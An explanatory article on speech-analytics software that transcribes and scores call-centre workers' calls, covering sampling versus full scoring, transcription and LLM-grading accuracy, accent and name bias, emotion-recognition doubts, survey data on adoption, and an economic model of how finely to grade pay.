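# Speech analytics at work: how software grades call-centre and other workers, and what it does to pay, productivity and autonomy

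## From sampled calls to scoring every call

Speech analytics is software that transcribes recorded conversations and analyses their words, sound or timing. Employers use it mostly in call centres, where it rates workers on each call they take. Managers use the ratings to coach staff, work out bonuses or decide whom to dismiss. Researchers treat this as a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers. Speech analytics grew out of the practice of supervisors listening in on a handful of calls.

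### Work in a call centre

Customers who ring a bank, an insurer or a telephone company usually join a queue. Software passes the caller at the front to the next free worker, so workers have little say over the pace. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, compares the queue to an assembly line. Much of the talk also follows a script. For *Making Call Center Jobs Better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 unionised US call-centre workers in late 2017. A quarter said they had to use the company's script word for word, and another 39% said they could change it only slightly.

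One important target is average handle time, the mean time a worker spends on a call, including time on hold. Christl describes a 2002 study of four British call centres by Peter Bain and colleagues. Targets there included keeping paperwork after a call below 4% of handle time and idle time, including toilet breaks, below 10% of the shift. If a call ran past ten minutes, a supervisor intervened. Some workers also had to persuade at least 37% of departing customers to stay.

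Workers' lists of targets have grown. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 workers at BT in Britain and at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Britain and Greece, carried out in 2022 and early 2023. One BT worker said they had started with ten or eleven targets and ended up with as many as sixteen. The researchers found many of the interviewees through trade unions and personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the targets work than of how many people mind them.

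Call-centre turnover is high, so a supervisor always has some team members whose work they don't yet know. The Global Call Centre Project, which covered 2,500 centres in 17 countries in 2004 and 2005, put median turnover at 20% a year, counting promotions and retirements as well as resignations and dismissals. The figure is old, though Christl still considers the project the most comprehensive survey of the industry's working conditions. More than half the workers it covered worked for subcontractors, which paid less than in-house centres and monitored more.

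### A few calls per worker

Call centres have traditionally assessed calls through quality assurance (QA), in which someone listens to a call, live or recorded, and fills in a form. In the centres that Bain and colleagues visited, supervisors marked product knowledge, the opening and closing of the call, listening skills and tone of voice. The marks added up to a numerical score, and part of the worker's bonus depended on that score.

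Christl cites a 2002 survey of managers at 167 British call centres, where about 26% of workers had somebody listening to their calls daily, 33% weekly and another 21% at least once a month. Only 9% of the centres told workers about the quality of their calls every day, whereas 39% gave them their electronic statistics daily. A computer could count calls all day at no extra cost, but a supervisor needs six minutes to hear a six-minute call. An employer would need roughly one listener for every worker on the phones to check every call by ear.

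So QA scores only a small sample of calls. A Teleperformance worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that her bonus depended on her statistics and two evaluations a week. If each evaluation covers one call and a worker takes sixty calls a day, five days a week, the evaluator would hear two of 300 calls.

When evaluators score only a few calls, luck affects the results. An evaluator might hear eight calls a month from each of two workers, a careful one who makes a mistake on 5% of calls and a careless one who makes a mistake on 10%. The careful worker has a 34% chance of at least one mistake in the sample (1 − 0.95⁸), and the careless worker has a 43% chance of none (0.9⁸). In about one month in seven (0.34 × 0.43), the careless worker's sample is free of mistakes while the careful worker's is not.

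Employers could therefore complain that they were paying for evidence too limited to act on. Sean O'Brady, co-author of the American survey, described the usual dispute in an interview with Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*. A manager would cite one bad call, and the union would answer that the training had been poor or that the worker had had a bad week in a good year. Workers had the opposite complaint, that one unlucky call could cost them money and that much depended on who was listening. In the interviews by Dencik and colleagues, a BT worker said that managers would "chop and change" what they monitored, and a worker in Greece said some supervisors were friendly while others misused their powers.

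### Effort that the employer cannot see

An employer pays for hours but wants effort, patience and care, which it can observe only in part. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the employer) depends on another (the agent, here the worker) whose effort it cannot fully observe. The employer therefore has to base pay and supervision on signals such as handle time, sales, customer ratings or a QA score.

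Luck distorts these signals, since a worker may get three furious callers in a row. At BT, managers track "adherence", which measures how closely a worker keeps to the scheduled times for breaks and calls. One worker pointed out that it falls when a customer stays on the line into the break.

Workers can also improve a signal without doing the job any better. Handle time is the clearest example, since a worker can shorten a call by solving the problem quickly or by getting rid of the customer. A BT interviewee described hurrying callers along because the calls were timed. The same interviewee recalled an older colleague, intelligent but not fast, who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. His cases took too long, and the company eventually "managed him out". He may have been a weak worker, but handle time alone could not show this, because it does not distinguish slowness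 from thoroughness.

If an employer ties a lot of pay to a poor measure of performance, workers bear the risk of bad luck and are tempted to pursue a good score rather than do good work. But tying no pay to it gives up a way to reward effort, so many employers combine a fixed wage with some variable pay, which depends on measured performance. A better measure would ease this trade-off, which is the main economic argument for processing every call.

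### Software on every call

Call centres had been recording conversations for years, but most recordings went unheard because listening to them cost too much. Software cut what economists call the monitoring cost, which here means the cost of turning a recording into a rating.

It did so in overlapping stages. In the 2000s the typical method was word spotting, which searches recordings for listed words and phrases, such as a greeting, a compulsory legal notice or the word "cancel". CallMiner, an American vendor, was already selling software for mining recorded conversations by 2005, when the CIA's venture capital firm pointed to its use in national security. During the 2010s vendors added trained classifiers, models that learn from examples to sort calls or parts of calls into categories such as "satisfied" or "frustrated". Some classifiers used tone, speed and volume as well as words. Software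 also began to rate calls while they were in progress. In 2018 a manager whose centre used CallMiner estimated that a worker saw three to five notifications a minute. Since about 2023 employers have also been able to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer the questions on a QA form from a whole transcript.

Processing every call removes the luck of the sample but not mistakes in the rating itself. A fault in the software can recur on call after call, whereas a supervisor in a bad mood would have misjudged only two. Christl retells several cases that the journalist Josh Dzieza reported in 2020. One system kept marking a worker down for negative emotion, although her managers praised her empathy and her other figures were excellent. Workers at an insurance call centre said that joyful laughter over the birth of a child had set off an empathy alarm, and that they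 could meet the software's requirements by saying "sorry" a lot. These anecdotes give no error rate, but they show that a score covering every call can still be gamed, just as handle time can.

Scoring every call also changes disputes. The careful worker in the earlier example, who makes mistakes on 5% of calls, would have a file of sixty mistakes after a month of 1,200 calls if the software caught them all. O'Brady told Isaacs that employers who already want someone gone, perhaps because the person complained about conditions or took a lot of leave, can now use transcripts from language models to "catch every error this person makes". Even top performers make mistakes, so a manager can assemble such a file on anyone, and according to O'Brady, arbitrators often fail to see the targeting. The union's old reply, that one bad call proves little, doesn't answer a file of sixty. A fair hearing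 would now have to compare the worker's error rate with everybody else's.

### What a score is for

Employers decide how to use the scores this software produces. The mildest use is training, in which a supervisor looks for calls that went wrong and goes through them with the worker. Scores can also help determine variable pay. One centre in the 2002 study based annual bonuses on whether workers had missed, met or exceeded their targets. More severe uses are warnings and dismissal. Performance data can also shape the working day, since contact-centre packages let managers route calls according to workers' skill profiles and past behaviour, and also schedule shifts and breaks.

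Patrick Briône writes in a policy paper for Acas, the British workplace conciliation service, that a good manager could use a monitoring tool to find workers who need help, while a bad one could use it to get rid of the bottom 10%. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that when employers used automated call assessment only for coaching, workers could put the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. When employers used it directly in performance evaluations, much of that context was lost and the results became partly arbitrary.

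In the American survey by Doellgast and O'Brady, about 70% of workers felt their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline, and around 30% agreed that it helped develop their skills. Stress was highest where heavy electronic monitoring was combined with frequent formal discipline, targets that workers thought unreasonable and pay they thought unfair. Stress was also higher among workers whose variable pay depended on individual results, and lower among those whose variable pay depended on team results.

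The percentages should be read with caution because union officials emailed the survey link to members, and the replies represent only about 5% of the workforce at the eight main employers. People with a grievance may well have been more likely to reply. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show that discipline causes the stress, since a badly run centre may produce both. But the pattern is consistent with the view that the use of the data matters at least as much as its collection, and some unions bargain on that basis. O'Brady mentions agreements that restrict managers' use of performance data to discipline workers, and one that forbids keyword searches to track calls.

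### How common the practice is

Nobody has reliable figures on how widely speech analytics is used. Vendors publish customer numbers as advertising. The large official surveys cover related practices rather than speech analytics itself, and their results differ considerably.

The closest match to speech analytics comes from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen kinds of tool that the managers could report, including software to monitor the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 55% of firms in the United States use software to monitor conversations and communications,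 compared with 8% in Japan and 6% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

The American figure may be somewhat inflated. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, which could reflect very heavy adoption or a tendency to answer yes. But that tendency could not fully explain a gap as wide as 55 to 6. Only 40% of Japanese firms use any algorithmic management, against 79% in the four European countries, yet Japanese firms are slightly more likely to monitor conversations. European firms seem reluctant to use conversation monitoring in particular. The OECD suggests regulation, attitudes and negotiation with workers as possible reasons for such reluctance, and O'Brady's research team examined cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

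Workers report more monitoring than the European managers do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, draws on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states, held in late 2024 and early 2025. Overall, 12% of workers said their employer digitally monitored calls or emails. The share was highest in Malta (25%), followed by Poland (19%). It was 11% in Germany, France and Spain, and 6% in Sweden and Finland. Among respondents in banking, it was 31%.

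These numbers are compatible with the OECD's lower one. They come from a wider question, because an employer can monitor calls without analysing what anyone says. The surveys also differ in whether they count firms or workers, and a few large firms can employ a great many workers. The 12% may itself be an underestimate, since people cannot report monitoring they do not know about.

In a 2024 survey reported in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance by any method. Clerical workers were among the groups most exposed to algorithmic management, and finance was among the sectors where it was most common.

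Speech analytics may spread further without many employers seeking it out. A report from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung finds that algorithmic management is moving into ordinary European offices and contact centres largely because suppliers build it into business software that firms already have. Christl's review of the market suggests the same. Genesys, whose system manages 720,000 contact-centre workers by the company's own count, offers CallMiner and similar products as apps that customers can add to the software they already run.

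## How a recorded conversation becomes a rating

Speech analytics software records a call, works out who is speaking, turns the sound into text and measures features of the words and voices. It then answers the questions on an evaluation form, adds up the answers and keeps a running total for each worker. Later steps rely on the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the rating and, at some employers, the worker's pay.

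### From sound to text

Suppose a customer rings her telephone company about a charge she doesn't recognise. The company requires the worker to greet her, check her identity, explain the charge and ask whether she needs anything else. To score the call, the software first has to separate the worker's words from the customer's.

Recording each side of a call separately makes it clear who said what. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (Brunello, Marzano and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that did this at Gap, an Italian contact-centre company whose workers were telephoning people for a survey. The system made two recordings of equal length, one for each person, with silence wherever the other was talking. If a phone system keeps both voices on one recording, software has to tell them apart by their sound, a step called diarisation. A mistake could attribute a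 customer's "this is ridiculous" to the worker.

The software at Gap then cut the worker's recording at the pauses and transcribed the pieces. The team tried Google's transcription service on 339 pieces that people had transcribed by hand, and found a word error rate of 18.7%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Leaving out very common words, such as articles and prepositions, hardly changed the result, so the errors affected meaningful words too.

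If each word had an independent 18.7% chance of being transcribed wrongly, a five-word phrase would be transcribed correctly only 36% of the time (0.813⁵). Real errors tend to cluster in noisy or mumbled passages, so more phrases than this come through correctly. The test also dates from 2017, and transcription has improved since. But even at an error rate of 5%, the same calculation gives a correct phrase only 77% of the time, and a search for the exact wording would miss the other 23%.

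### Words, points and silences

The simplest way to use a transcript is to search it for particular phrases. Christl, who went through several thousand pages of documentation from the vendor Genesys for his 2023 study, lists some that companies using its software could look for. They include "cancel my account" and "sue", and phrases a worker shouldn't say, such as "calm down" or "I just work here". The software could also report that a required phrase, such as a greeting, was missing.

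Genesys used the same searches to calculate a sentiment score, meant to show how positive or negative a conversation was. Phrases such as "perfect" and "thank you" earned positive points, and "unacceptable" and "unfair" earned negative ones. In one report that Christl reproduces, the worker scored +27 and the customer −30 in a call lasting 3 minutes and 24 seconds, so the call scored −3 overall. He interprets this to mean that the worker partly calmed an unhappy customer.

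The total alone doesn't support that reading, though it is plausible. A worker who said almost nothing to a mildly irritated customer could also finish on −3. The points also don't show what the customer was unhappy about. The woman with the strange charge on her bill may say "unfair" four times, always about the charge rather than the worker. Genesys warned that some of its example keywords were too short or too simple to use.

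Other measurements come from timing and sound. Genesys could mark silences and interruptions. Observe.AI, another vendor, advertised analysis of tone of voice, speaking rate and volume. Some systems work from the raw sound alone. Ahmed, Sivarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven subjective performance evaluation*, cut calls from an Egyptian property company into 25-millisecond slices, starting a new slice every 10 milliseconds. They described each slice with 13 numbers that summarise how its energy is spread across frequencies. A six-minute call becomes about 470,000 numbers, which a trained model searches for patterns that went with particular labels in its training data.

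These measurements describe the call fairly objectively, but whether a twenty-second silence counts against the worker depends on why it happened. A worker may have a good reason to be silent, such as reading through an old bill.

### Answering the questions on the form

Next, the software turns measurements into judgements, such as whether the worker checked the caller's identity. It can do this in three main ways.

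One method is a rule written by someone who knows the business, for instance that "date of birth" or "postcode" must occur near the start of the call. A supervisor can read the rule and see why a call failed it, but the rule also fails workers who ask "and when were you born?" instead. A trained classifier handles varied wording better because it learns from labelled passages which words and word sequences go with each answer. Brunello and colleagues tried both methods at Gap and got consistently better results by combining them.

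A large language model receives the transcript, the question and the permitted answers, and picks one of the answers. It needs no hand-written patterns or labelled examples from the employer. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), based on research done at Observe.AI, describes a model that answers each question yes or no, gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, and writes coaching notes on the worker's strengths and weaknesses. In the Genesys system that Christl documented, a supervisor still filled in the form, with the sentiment score and highlighted passages alongside.

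Some companies now use a cheaper variant called a decision model, which chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each, but cannot write text. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared decision models with large language models for Dialpad, a company that sells contact-centre software, in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*. At list prices in November 2026, the commercial models they tested cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per thousand requests. Ten questions about one call would cost a few cents at most.

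All three methods depend on what is in the transcript. If an automated menu checked the customer's identity before the worker picked up, the software can correctly find no identity check in the conversation and still mark the worker down unfairly.

### From answers to a total, and sometimes to pay

An employer then decides how much each answer is worth. At the telephone company, the greeting might count for 10 points, the identity check for 30, the explanation of the charge for 40 and the closing question for 20. If the transcript garbles "date of birth" and the software marks the identity check as missing, a perfect call scores 70. This error lowers the worker's average by a tenth of a point if it happens on one call in 300, and by three points if it happens on one call in ten.

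Managers choose the weights, although the resulting score looks like a measurement. A CallMiner screen from Christl's study gives a worker an "agent quality" score of 87.5 and notes that politeness and compliments were lacking and that speech was easy to understand. A judgement about compliments can hardly be precise to half a point. Employers can show workers the full number or only a few broad grades, and the next section models that choice.

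Some software also uses the total to calculate variable pay. NICE, another large vendor, sold a module that combined a quality score with average handle time, schedule adherence and customer satisfaction. One sample screen showed a worker receiving $1,000 based on the combined figure. Another showed top performers, who had reached between 116% and 132% of their targets, receiving between $840 and $1,700. The screens came from marketing material, which did not make clear whether these sums were bonuses or whole wages. In either case, a misheard phrase could affect a worker's earnings, because the payment is calculated from a score that is itself calculated from a transcript.

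### Prompts during the call

Some software also prompts workers during the conversation. The best-known example in Christl's study is Cogito, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with early money from the US defence research agency DARPA. Cogito claimed that its software measured more than 200 indicators of emotional state. When the software detected a negative emotion in the customer, it prompted the worker to show "empathy" and connect with the caller. It could also prompt the worker to respond faster or show more "energy". Supervisors saw a list of such events for the whole team, including long silences, interruptions and speaking too fast.

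CallMiner worked in a similar way. One of its screens reported "product dissatisfaction" and advised the worker to show empathy.

Live prompts are attractive because they can help while a customer is still angry, when a review next week would be too late. They are also harder to contest than a score, because a worker who thinks a prompt is wrong has only a second or two, in the middle of a conversation, to decide whether to obey it, and can't first ask someone to play the recording. If supervisors can see the prompts, ignoring a bad one is also risky.

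### How often software and people agree

In the most direct recent test of automated marking, the Dialpad study, Laskar and colleagues gave 22 models two sets of yes/no questions about real calls. The models' accuracy ranged from 73% to 88% on 1,036 questions about whether a call met a quality criterion, and from 75% to 88% on 2,938 questions about whether the worker had carried out a particular step.

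An accuracy of 88% is respectable for a single question, but software that accurate would complete a ten-question form without an error only 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰) if its mistakes were independent. The total score for one call is therefore likely to include at least one wrong answer, although errors that raise scores and errors that lower them partly cancel out over a month.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a model performs when one answer is much more common than the other. If workers carry out a step on 80% of calls, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time but would never find an omission. Laskar and colleagues also report macro-F1, a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however rare either is. On the questions about steps, a decision model called Clef has an accuracy of 85% but a macro-F1 of 76%, so it does worse on the rarer answer. That answer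 is presumably "no", the one that gets a worker into trouble.

Confidence scores offer a partial remedy. On these questions, three of the decision models were right 91% to 96% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%. An employer could accept the confident answers and have a person review the rest. The study recommends human review before any use with serious consequences.

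The meaning of "right" is uncertain here because the models had to match labels already stored in Dialpad's systems, and nobody documented how those labels were produced. If careful human graders produced them, the 88% measures agreement with people, but if older software produced some of them, it partly measures resemblance to that software. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found a wider spread on their own material, with 18 language models scoring between 66% and 94% and averaging 82%. Both studies come from companies that sell this kind of software, though neither set of results seems promotional.

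Human graders disagree with each other as well. Grading forms include items such as listening and tone of voice, which are open to interpretation. Ahmed and colleagues had two call-centre supervisors, with five and eight years' experience, sort 859 audio files into three groups. One group covered the technical core of the job, and the other two covered matters of subjective judgement, such as the worker's fluency or the customer's frustration. The supervisors agreed on 772 files, or 90%.

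Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most files belonged in the first group. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The supervisors' kappa was 0.77, a little below the 0.8 that the researchers cite as the usual standard. The supervisors were experienced and had just trained together, and they were only sorting files, which is probably easier than grading the quality of a call.

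The supervisors' 90% and the software's 88% can't be compared directly, because the tasks were different. A fair comparison requires several people and the software to grade the same calls independently. Large validation studies don't always do this. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained people labelled 12,980 records, and the automated evaluator matched them closely, with a macro-F1 of 0.93. But only one person labelled each record, so the study could not show how often the people would have agreed with each other. It also tested how well the software sorted conversations by topic and purpose, which are easier to judge than whether somebody was courteous.

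Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with human judges on telecom and retail calls handled by AI agents. The results may not apply to calls handled by human workers. They conclude that employers should use software for the criteria it can judge reliably and people for those that depend on context. On the telephone company's form, software would probably score the greeting and a person would score the quality of the explanation.

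### Whether a voice reveals an emotion

Cogito called its customer-experience score an "objective measure" of how a customer perceived a call, and CallMiner promised objective scores for emotion and effort. Christl cites several scholars who seriously doubt that such scores are accurate or even meaningful.

The dispute is partly about whether software can identify feelings from the sound of a voice. It can measure volume, pitch and speed well, but naming a feeling from them is a guess, because different feelings can sound alike. People speak louder and faster both when they are furious and when they are delighted. The empathy alarm set off by laughter over a newborn child, described in the previous section, is an error of this kind. Accents, illness, a bad headset or a naturally flat voice can also affect the sound regardless of feeling.

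The training labels cause a second difficulty. A program learns what counts as "frustrated" from recordings that people have labelled, and the labellers had no access to what the speaker felt either. At best, the program learns to predict how a listener would describe a voice. Vendors could reasonably defend using those predictions for feedback on how a worker comes across, since customers also have only the voice to go on, and a worker who sounds bored gives poor service whatever they feel. But this defence doesn't support a claim to detect emotional states, and it assumes that the labellers hear voices as the company's customers do.

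The technology makes a lot of mistakes even at the task it is trained to do. Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to reproduce the supervisors' sorting from the sound of the calls. It was 75% accurate, which they describe as comparable with studies of emotion recognition. They had only about seven hours of calls, by six workers at one company.

Christl suggests that companies may not care much whether the software's readings are valid, as long as it helps them reach their business goals. Prompts might raise customer satisfaction even if the emotion readings behind them are poor, just as reminders to be friendly might work at random intervals. That would justify the prompts but not the scores. A worker whose bonus depends on an emotion score has a strong interest in whether it measures anything. The EU now restricts emotion recognition at work, as a later section explains.

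### Names, accents and dialects

Software may make more mistakes about some workers than about others, which would be more serious than random mistakes that affect everyone alike. This can happen both when it transcribes a call and when it judges the text.

To test the judging stage, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real transcripts, changed details that should make no difference, and measured how often a model's yes-or-no verdict changed. A second language model checked that each altered transcript still meant the same thing. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Swapping the worker's name for one associated with another ethnic group changed about 6% of verdicts on average. Adding linguistic cues as well, such as a few words of Spanish for a worker with a Hispanic name, raised the figure to nearly 10%.

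Information about a worker's past performance had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4% of verdicts. If software keeps records on workers, a bad month could therefore affect the next month's rating. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. More accurate models weren't reliably fairer, so an employer cannot judge a model's fairness by its accuracy.

A flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. If a new name turned as many passes into failures as failures into passes, no group would lose on average, although individual workers would still get arbitrary marks. Some flips may also be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run. The test is therefore stronger evidence that verdicts are unstable than that they favour any particular group.

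It also starts from a finished transcript, so it cannot capture what happens when software mishears an accent. The overall error rate of 18.7% at Gap doesn't capture this either, because it is an average over speakers and the rate for one worker could be much higher. Brunello and colleagues trained their own transcription model on less than ten hours of speech, so some regional accents are likely to be rare or absent in the training data. The Dialpad study reports accuracy by task, not by accent.

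Christl notes that Genesys's software might not recognise some regional dialects reliably, and that employers could encourage workers to use standard speech instead. This would improve the transcripts, but it would also make workers responsible for a weakness in the software, and customers from the same region might prefer the dialect.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Scoring more calls reduces sampling error, which comes from chance differences between the sampled calls and the rest, but not systematic error, which skews scores in the same direction each time.

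Suppose a worker would pass 80% of all calls if every one were checked perfectly. If only 5 calls are checked each month, the worker will score 60% or less in about one month in four, and 100% in about one month in three. With 500 calls, the score will nearly always fall between 76% and 84%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of calls. For 5 calls it is √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or about 18 percentage points, and for 500 calls it is 1.8 points.

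Suppose two workers, Anna and Beth, both say a required phrase on 90% of their calls. The software misses the phrase 5% of the time in Anna's accent and 15% of the time in Beth's, and never reports a phrase that nobody said. These error rates are invented. Anna's expected score is 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) and Beth's is 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85). The nine-point gap comes entirely from the software, and scoring more calls would measure the gap more precisely but not reduce it.

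A bonus threshold makes the effect much larger. If the employer pays a bonus to everyone who scores at least 80%, the chances of getting it in a given month are roughly as follows.

| Calls scored in the month | Anna's chance of a bonus | Beth's chance of a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 66% |
| 50 | 90% | 35% |
| 500 | over 99% | under 4% |

Beth does the job exactly as well as Anna. When a supervisor samples only a few calls, chance masks much of the software's bias against Beth, and she still gets her bonus in two months out of three. She almost never gets it when the software scores every call. Comparing scores with colleagues' would help a worker whose manager has picked out a few bad calls, but in Beth's case it would only seem to confirm that she is below average.

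The employer can correct this if it knows what share of phrases the software catches for each accent group. Dividing each score by that share gives 90% for both women (85.5/0.95 and 76.5/0.85). To find the shares, people have to listen to a sample of calls from each group, which requires some of the human labour the software was meant to replace. The employer also has to sort workers by accent, which many of them would resent.

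Listening again to the calls that the software marked as failures avoids that sorting. Out of every 1,000 calls, Beth says the phrase on 900 and leaves it out on 100. The software misses the phrase on 135 of the 900, so her record shows 235 failures, 57% of which are false. Anna's record shows 145 failures, of which 31% are false. A manager who played even ten of Beth's failed calls would probably notice the problem, but somebody needs the time to listen and the authority to change the score.

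## A model of how finely to grade workers

An employer whose software scores every call can pay workers by the exact score, or sort them into a few grades such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" and pay a bonus for the better grades. Li and Yang (2020) model this choice in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*. Their motivating example comes from a 2013 newspaper report on speech analytics in call centres.

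### What the employer chooses

The model has one employer and one worker. The worker can choose high effort, which lowers the worker's utility by c, or low effort, which doesn't lower it. The employer can't see the effort, only performance data, such as the wording and tone of a month's calls, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck.

The employer first commits to a grading rule and to the pay for each grade. The worker then chooses how hard to work, the calls take place, the software assigns a grade and the employer pays. Pay can't go below zero, so the employer can withhold a bonus but can't impose a fine. The worker is risk-averse, so they would rather have a certain $100 than an even chance of $200 or nothing.

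The employer wants high effort at the lowest total cost, which is

expected pay + μ × H.

Here H is the amount of information in the rating and μ is the cost of processing each unit of it, so the monitoring cost is μ × H. H depends only on how likely each grade is, and it rises whenever the employer splits one grade into two. In the simplest version, H depends only on the number of grades. Another version uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the grade is.

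### Sorting records by evidence of effort

Suppose a certain record of calls turns up in 20% of months when the worker tries hard and in 10% of months when the worker doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, or 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Li and Yang subtract this ratio from 1 to get the record's z-value, which is also 0.5. The z-value is positive if the record is evidence of effort, negative if it is evidence against effort, and 0 if the record is equally likely either way. A grade's z-value is the average z-value of the records in it, weighted by how often a worker who tries hard produces each one.

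The worker will try hard if the extra utility from pay is at least c. Utility is the value of money to the worker, written u(w) for pay w. If P(A) is a hard-working worker's chance of getting grade A, the condition is

Σ P(A) × u(w(A)) × z(A) ≥ c.

The calls enter this condition only through z, so the best grading rule reduces any number of measurements to a single ranking. Dencik and colleagues' interviewee at BT had as many as sixteen targets, and in the model each would count only as far as it helps to show whether a worker is trying. If workers give the compulsory greeting on 99% of calls whether they try or not, the greeting should barely count, however easily software can check it.

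Each grade should also cover one unbroken range of z. Suppose a record with a z of 0.1 earns the bonus while an equally common record with a z of 0.3 doesn't. If the employer swapped them, the chance of each grade and the monitoring cost would stay the same, but the bonus would depend more on effort. The employer could then pay a slightly smaller bonus and still get high effort. Such swaps save money until every record in a higher grade has a higher z than every record in a lower one. Merging two grades with the same z also saves monitoring costs without weakening incentives.

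### What happens when processing gets cheaper

If μ falls, the best rating carries at least as much information as before, and expected pay falls or stays the same. The proof takes only a few lines. Let W and H be expected pay and information at the low price μ, and W′ and H′ the same quantities at the high price μ′. Each plan is the cheapest at its own price, so

W + μH ≤ W′ + μH′ and W′ + μ′H′ ≤ W + μ′H.

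Adding the two inequalities gives (μ′ − μ)(H′ − H) ≤ 0, so H is at least as large as H′. The first inequality then implies that W is no larger than W′. If the monitoring cost depends only on the number of grades, that number also rises or stays the same.

The result concerns what one employer pays for a fixed level of effort. It leaves out bargaining power and competition between employers, which a later section covers.

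### Two grades, three grades and more

Li and Yang work through an example in which a worker's utility from pay w is √w and z is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2 when the worker tries hard. The monitoring cost depends only on the number of grades, N. They show that, for any set of grades, the lowest expected pay is c² divided by the sum of P × z² over the grades with a positive z.

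With two grades, the employer pays a bonus to workers whose z is above a chosen cut. Half of hard-working workers pass a cut at 0, but passing it is weak evidence of effort, and expected pay is 32c². Passing a cut at 1/3 is much stronger evidence, but only a sixth of hard-working workers do so, so the bonus has to be very large and expected pay is 34.6c². The best cut is 1/6, which lowers expected pay to 27c². With N grades, the best cut points are (2n − 1)/(4N − 2), for n from 1 to N − 1.

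Both the 2018 preprint of Li and Yang's paper and the journal version have a minus sign before the monitoring cost in the problem that produces these cut points. It should be a plus, as it is in their later proof that a solution exists, because the employer minimises the sum of both costs. The error doesn't affect the cut points, which hold for any given number of grades.

Li and Yang report the cut points but not the pay, so the pay figures below are calculated from their formula. With two grades, a hard-working worker reaches the top grade with probability 1/3, and that grade's z-value is also 1/3. The effort condition becomes 1/3 × √w × 1/3 = c, so √w = 9c and the bonus is 81c². With three grades, the cuts are at 1/10 and 3/10. The upper two grades each have probability 1/5 and have z-values of 1/5 and 2/5. Utility from pay should rise in proportion to z, and the effort condition then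 gives utilities of 5c and 10c, or pay of 25c² and 100c².

| Number of grades | Pay in each grade | Chance of each grade with high effort | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0; 81c² | 2/3; 1/3 | 27c² |
| 3 | 0; 25c²; 100c² | 3/5; 1/5; 1/5 | 25c² |
| 4 | 0; 12.25c²; 49c²; 110.25c² | 4/7; 1/7; 1/7; 1/7 | 24.5c² |
| No limit | 0 up to 144c² | half get nothing | 24c² |

Expected utility from pay is the same in every row. With two grades it is 1/3 × 9c = 3c, and with three it is 1/5 × 5c + 1/5 × 10c = 3c. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves the worker with 2c, however many grades there are.

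Suppose c² is $10 a month. With two grades, the worker gets $810 in one month out of three and nothing otherwise, an average of $270 a month. With three grades, the average is $250. Because the payments are uneven, the worker values either scheme only as much as a guaranteed $90 (9c²), and the rest compensates for risk. The employer could not just pay a flat $90, since the worker would then have no reason to try. But a finer scale spreads the same incentive over smaller steps, so the employer spends $20 less on compensating for risk and the worker is no worse off.

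The savings from each extra grade shrink quickly. Expected pay with N grades is 24c² + 6c²/(N(N − 1)), so adding a fourth grade saves another $5 a month, a fifth saves $2 and a tenth saves 17 cents. Even an unlimited number of grades would save only $30 of the original $270. In this example, very cheap software is a good reason to go from two grades to four, which saves $25 a month, but going from four to a hundred would save less than $5 more.

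The cost of software is also unlikely to depend much on the number of grades. A language model can probably mark a call out of ten for about the same price as marking it pass or fail. The larger costs of a fine scale may come later, when managers have to explain to a worker why a month was worth a 6 and not a 7, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce those costs.

### Better data is not the same as finer grades

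The example holds the performance data fixed and changes only the number of grades. Li and Yang leave out the cost of better recording equipment, which they treat as a separate setup cost. Speech analytics often changes both the data and the number of grades, because an employer that used to hear eight calls a month now has data on all of them.

Better data, by contrast, leaves the worker worse off. Suppose it widens the range of z from between −1/2 and 1/2 to between −3/4 and 3/4, so that the records separate high from low effort more clearly. With two grades, expected pay falls from 27c² to 12c², or from $270 to $120. The worker's expected utility from pay falls from 3c to 2c, or from 2c to c after subtracting the cost of effort.

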